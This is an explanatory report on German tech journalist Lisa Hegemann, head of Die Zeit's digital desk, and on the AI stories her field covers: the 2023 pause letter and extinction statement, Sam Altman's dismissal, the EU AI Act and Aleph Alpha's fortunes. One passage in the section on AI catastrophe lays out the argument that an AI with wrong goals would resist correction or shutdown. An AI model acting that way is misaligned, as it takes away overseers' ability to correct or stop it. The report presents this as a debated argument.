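# Lisa Hegemann's journalism on artificial intelligence at Die Zeit

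## Who is Lisa Hegemann, and what does she do at Die Zeit?

Lisa Hegemann is a German technology journalist. At the weekly newspaper Die Zeit, she heads the digital desk (Digital-Ressort), which covers technology, the internet and AI. Someone interested in AI policy might come across her mainly because Die Zeit is written for a general audience, and many Germans who never read technical papers or draft laws learn about AI from newspapers like it.

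Since the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, much AI journalism has been about generative AI, which means systems that produce text, images or code from a user's request. Developers train these systems on very large amounts of existing material, and the systems use the patterns they learn from it to make something new.

Hegemann runs Die Zeit's digital desk ("leitet das Digital-Ressort der ZEIT"), according to the programme notes for the paper's podcast *Geht da noch was?*. She hosts the podcast, a fortnightly show about the small struggles of everyday life, with her colleague Rose Tremlett. The notes are undated, but they head a list of episodes whose newest entry is from 18 May 2026, so she very probably still had the job that spring, unless the text was out of date. The notes don't include when she took over the desk, where she trained or whom she worked for earlier.

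Other descriptions call her an editor at Zeit Online, which can be the same job, because a head of desk is also an editor and Zeit Online was for years the name of the newspaper's website. *Why Zeit Online created team to lead investigative and data stories*, on the trade site journalism.co.uk, introduces it as the newspaper's website. A 2023 European Forum Alpbach speaker page for one of Hegemann's colleagues, *Alisa Schellenberg*, describes it as the online department of Germany's largest weekly newspaper. By June 2026 the website was called Die Zeit, although its account on Twitter (now X) was still @zeitonline.

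Hegemann's desk is responsible for digital as a subject, which has its own section on the site next to politics, business and science. The desk doesn't run the website.

### An AI episode for beginners

*Geht da noch was?* is mostly about things like self-discipline and how to argue with a partner, but the episode of 18 May 2026 was about AI, which a listener had suggested. Hegemann and Tremlett talked for 51 minutes about how to use AI sensibly in daily life, for people who felt they had missed the start and wanted to catch up without embarrassing themselves.

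Their main guest was Sebastian Horn, deputy editor-in-chief and Director AI of Die Zeit, who helped found the podcast. He explained which language model suits which purpose, and why the exact wording of a request matters less than it used to. Two colleagues described their own experiments. Henrik Oerding, an editor who covers digital subjects, had programmed his own website with Claude Code, a coding tool from the American company Anthropic. David Will, a trainee journalist, had let an AI program called OpenClaw control his computer, but had reservations about recommending this.

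The programme notes describe three groups of people. Some already let AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) organise their whole lives. Others tried ChatGPT once in 2022 and have been convinced ever since that AI is overrated. The third group, for whom the episode is intended, thought much the same until early 2026, when the programmer Matt Shumer wrote in a widely shared essay that AI had taken over important parts of his job and would soon do the same to everyone else's.

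The notes may not reflect Hegemann's own attitude to AI. They make fun of both enthusiasts and people who dismiss the technology, and they take for granted that AI is worth learning to use. But they are unsigned, and Die Zeit attributes the explanations to Horn rather than to either host. A self-improvement podcast would probably take a practical, encouraging line on almost any subject, so the tone isn't much evidence of what Hegemann thinks about AI policy or the technology's dangers. Her own remarks in the conversation would be better evidence.

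### What a head of desk decides

A head of desk usually decides which stories the desk covers, who writes them and when they are ready to publish. Much of this is planning and coordination. For example, Lisa Caspari, another journalist at the same publisher, was deputy head of the politics, economy and society desk at Zeit Online from 2018 to 2022, according to the European Press Prize's profile *Lisa Caspari*. Her duties included coordinating coverage of the 2021 federal election. After that role, she returned to focusing on political reporting and editing.

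Hegemann can influence many articles that she doesn't write. An article by someone on her desk may show that she thought the subject worth covering, but not that she agrees with its argument. An editor may well commission a piece because she expects readers to disagree about it.

Die Zeit also publishes plenty of AI coverage that Hegemann may have no part in. When Anthropic released a restricted version of its Mythos model in June 2026, Benzing's *Anthropic veröffentlicht einen Teil von umstrittenem KI-Modell* (2026) covered the release for the business section. A day later, Die Zeit published *Thüringer Digitalminister würde KI-Verwendung kennzeichnen* (2026), a news item that, according to its headline, is about the Thuringian state digital minister's willingness to label his use of AI. The item has no named author and lists the German news agency dpa among its keywords, so it is probably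 agency copy. Others in the newsroom also have digital expertise. When Zeit Online set up its investigative and data journalism team, it chose Kai Biermann, a specialist in digital affairs and data protection, as one of the team's leaders.

### Reports, analyses and commentaries

Even when an article carries Hegemann's name, how much it reveals about her opinions depends on its type. A report describes what happened, an analysis explains what it means, and a commentary gives the author's own judgement.

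In the short summary above her Mythos report, for example, Benzing writes that Anthropic has made a restricted version of the model public and that German authorities are warning of cyberattacks carried out with its help. The warning comes from the authorities, and a reader can't tell from it whether Benzing shares their concern. The headline calls the model "umstritten" (controversial), but this only means that people disagree about it. Headlines are also a poor guide to a writer's views, since at many newspapers an editor writes them.

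In an analysis of the same release, the author might ask how much the restrictions limit what an attacker can do, or why Anthropic chose to publish at that point. To answer, she has to decide which experts to believe and which risks to take seriously. Her choices show something of how she thinks, but not what she would want done. Someone could conclude that the model makes attacks easier and still favour its release, for instance because defenders need it too.

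A signed commentary by Hegemann would be the best written evidence of her views on AI, because a commentary is the only format in which she would have to say whether Anthropic was right. A report under her name would mostly show what she had found out and what she thought her readers needed to know.

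## What has she written about ChatGPT, OpenAI and warnings of AI catastrophe?

None of Hegemann's signed articles or spoken remarks on ChatGPT, OpenAI or the danger of an AI catastrophe was available, so this report can't say what she thinks about them. She may well have written about these subjects, since they have been among the biggest stories in her field since 2022. Much of the public argument about them goes back to two open warnings about AI and a crisis at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, all in 2023.

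### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model than the one behind the original ChatGPT. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter's signatories warned of an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. According to the German broadcaster DW, the signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk and the head of Stability AI. The leading labs didn't pause and have since released many models more powerful than GPT-4.

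In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Unlike the pause letter, the statement included no call to stop anything, so a company could sign it and carry on as before.

The usual argument for existential risk (the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) starts from the fact that developers can't reliably give an AI system exactly the goals they intend. A system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction, because it couldn't achieve that goal if people changed it or switched the system off. If the system were also much more capable than people, they might not be able to stop it.

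Some critics found this too speculative, since no system in 2023 could have done anything of the kind. People who take the risk seriously reply that clear evidence might come too late to act on, and that even a small chance of extinction deserves a lot of attention.

Others thought the warnings distracted from harm that AI was already doing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers argued this in a response to the pause letter, citing the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. But governments can work on both current harm and the risk of catastrophe, and some measures, such as making companies disclose how they build and test their models, could help with both.

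Some people also suspected that talk of extinction was good publicity. An executive who calls his product dangerous is also telling investors that it is powerful, and he may welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. But this doesn't explain why academics like Bengio signed, and a company can profit from a warning that is true. So even if Hegemann had written that AI companies benefit from such warnings, that wouldn't show whether she thinks the danger is real.

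### Altman's dismissal and return

On Friday, 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Late the following Tuesday, the company announced that he would return and the board would change. The directors could remove him because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and their duty was to its mission of making AI benefit humanity, rather than to investors. But most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, and the board would then have had little left to control.

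When OpenAI's board removed Altman, it said he had not been consistently candid with the directors. It didn't mention safety, although many commentators saw the removal as a conflict between safety and commercial interests. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, said in 2024 that he had repeatedly withheld information from them, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

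Fanny Hidvegi, a digital rights activist in Brussels quoted by DW, thought the episode also highlighted how much power a few corporate leaders were gaining. She thought it would be a problem for so few people to control such an important technology even if it never threatened humanity's survival.

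## What has she written about the EU AI Act and European AI companies?

None of Hegemann's signed articles on the AI Act or European AI companies was available, so her position on them is unknown. The biggest German argument about them, in late 2023, was over whether the EU should set binding rules for companies that build the most capable models, and whether Europe's own AI companies could cope with such rules.

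### What the law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, mostly regulates what people use AI for, with more duties for riskier uses. It bans a few uses, such as real-time biometric surveillance in public places, with some exceptions for the police. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, have to meet safety requirements before they go on the EU market, as Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024) explains. Chatbots have to make clear that they are machines, and most other software has no new duties.

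A model like the one behind ChatGPT doesn't fit this scheme well, because the same model can write a birthday poem or screen job applicants. The law therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which people in the 2023 debate called foundation models. Developers generally have to document how a model works, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the law presumes the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer also has to test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

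The developer has these duties before anyone uses the model to do harm. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, a scholarly analysis, calls this a shift from reactive to proactive regulation, but leaves open how well it can be enforced.

The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament followed in June 2023. The three then settled the text in closed negotiations called a trilogue. These ended on 8 December 2023 after 36 hours of talks, according to AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour.

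The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases until December 2027.

Germany missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for member states to name the authorities that would enforce the AI Act because its governing coalition had collapsed, according to Science Media Center Germany's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. The Bundestag passed the necessary law in June 2026 and made the Federal Network Agency the main supervisor, according to AI News Daily's *Bundesnetzagentur Becomes AI Watchdog* (2026), a podcast citing the German technology site heise.

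### The dispute of November 2023

The rules for general-purpose models nearly didn't make it into the law. In November 2023, with the trilogue almost over, talks stalled after Germany, France and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties for breaking them. The three countries argued that the risk lies in how people use AI rather than in the technology itself.

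The three governments were worried about falling further behind. Before a hearing in May 2023, the Bundestag's digital committee asked Jonas Andrulis, the founder of the Heidelberg AI company Aleph Alpha, how Germany could avoid merely buying other countries' models. In the question, reprinted in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, the committee stated that almost three quarters of large foundation models came from the United States and another 15 percent from China. Aleph Alpha and its French competitor Mistral were the obvious candidates to prevent this dependence, and many observers thought that lobbying by the two companies lay behind the governments' proposal. Mistral had a well-connected advocate in its adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister.

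Critics replied that codes of conduct would mostly benefit the American companies, which had the most powerful models. In *AI Act*, an interview for the news service Table.Media (Visser, 2023), Daniel Privitera, who heads the Center for AI Risks and Impacts (KIRA), said that Europe would harm itself by letting US developers write their own rules. He wanted strict rules only for the strongest models. This would have addressed much of the governments' worry, because few European companies could afford to train such a model.

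The final deal was close to what Privitera wanted. The duties are binding, but the heaviest ones apply only above the computing threshold, and Aleph Alpha's models were far below it at the time. The codes still have a smaller role. A developer can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that it meets its legal duties. Aleph Alpha and Mistral both signed the code in 2025.

Bitkom (2023), the German digital industry association, still said the deal went too far on generative AI and called it a political "Schaufenster-Erfolg" (a success for show). Aleph Alpha called the new requirements demanding and expected compliance to take more work, but thought the effect on European innovation would depend on how the EU put the rules into practice. Table.Media's opinion piece *Base model regulation in the AI Act* (2023) argued that the two tiers would help European start-ups and wouldn't harm Aleph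 Alpha.

### What happened to Aleph Alpha

In November 2023, in the middle of this dispute, Aleph Alpha announced more than 500 million dollars in funding from investors including Bosch and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. It later emerged that only a little over 100 million euros of this was ordinary investment in the company, and that much of the rest was research money from a foundation linked to the Schwarz Group. The funding was therefore weaker evidence than it first appeared that Germany could pay for a competitor to OpenAI.

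In March 2024, *How Jonas Andrulis aims to strengthen Germany as an AI base* (Lüber, 2024) still described Aleph Alpha as "a leading light" in generative AI. That September, Andrulis said that having a European language model was no longer enough to sustain a business. Aleph Alpha turned to software that helps companies and public authorities use AI, including models from other developers.

Aleph Alpha continued to develop some models. In October 2026 it presented Kolibri, a specialised language model for public administration and industry, under the slogan "Souveräne KI made in Germany" (sovereign AI made in Germany), according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026). By then it had agreed to merge with Cohere, a Canadian AI company that sells only to businesses and governments. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, an agency report from 29 October 2026, describes the merger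 as effectively a takeover by Cohere. The combined company has headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and Heidelberg remains a central research site.

The AI Act probably wasn't the main reason for any of this. Aleph Alpha changed its business almost a year before the rules for general-purpose models applied, and the most demanding ones wouldn't have covered its models anyway. The prospect of regulation might have put off some investors or customers, but competing with American companies that spent many times as much on training seems a much bigger problem. Mistral, which faces the same law, has raised 3 billion euros for its expansion, according to a headline in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung. This shows that a European company can attract a lot of money despite the rules, though they may still be a burden to Mistral.

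Whether the merger is a defeat for European independence depends on what people wanted from it. Anyone who hoped for a leading AI developer under German control didn't get one. The Schwarz Group is leading a funding round for Cohere of up to 7 billion Canadian dollars (about 4.7 billion euros), but the other investors include the Canadian government and the American chipmaker Nvidia. The result may still be good enough for a German public authority that mainly wants to keep its data out of American data centres, because Cohere's models can run on a customer's own servers, even offline, and the Schwarz Group plans to offer them in its own cloud.
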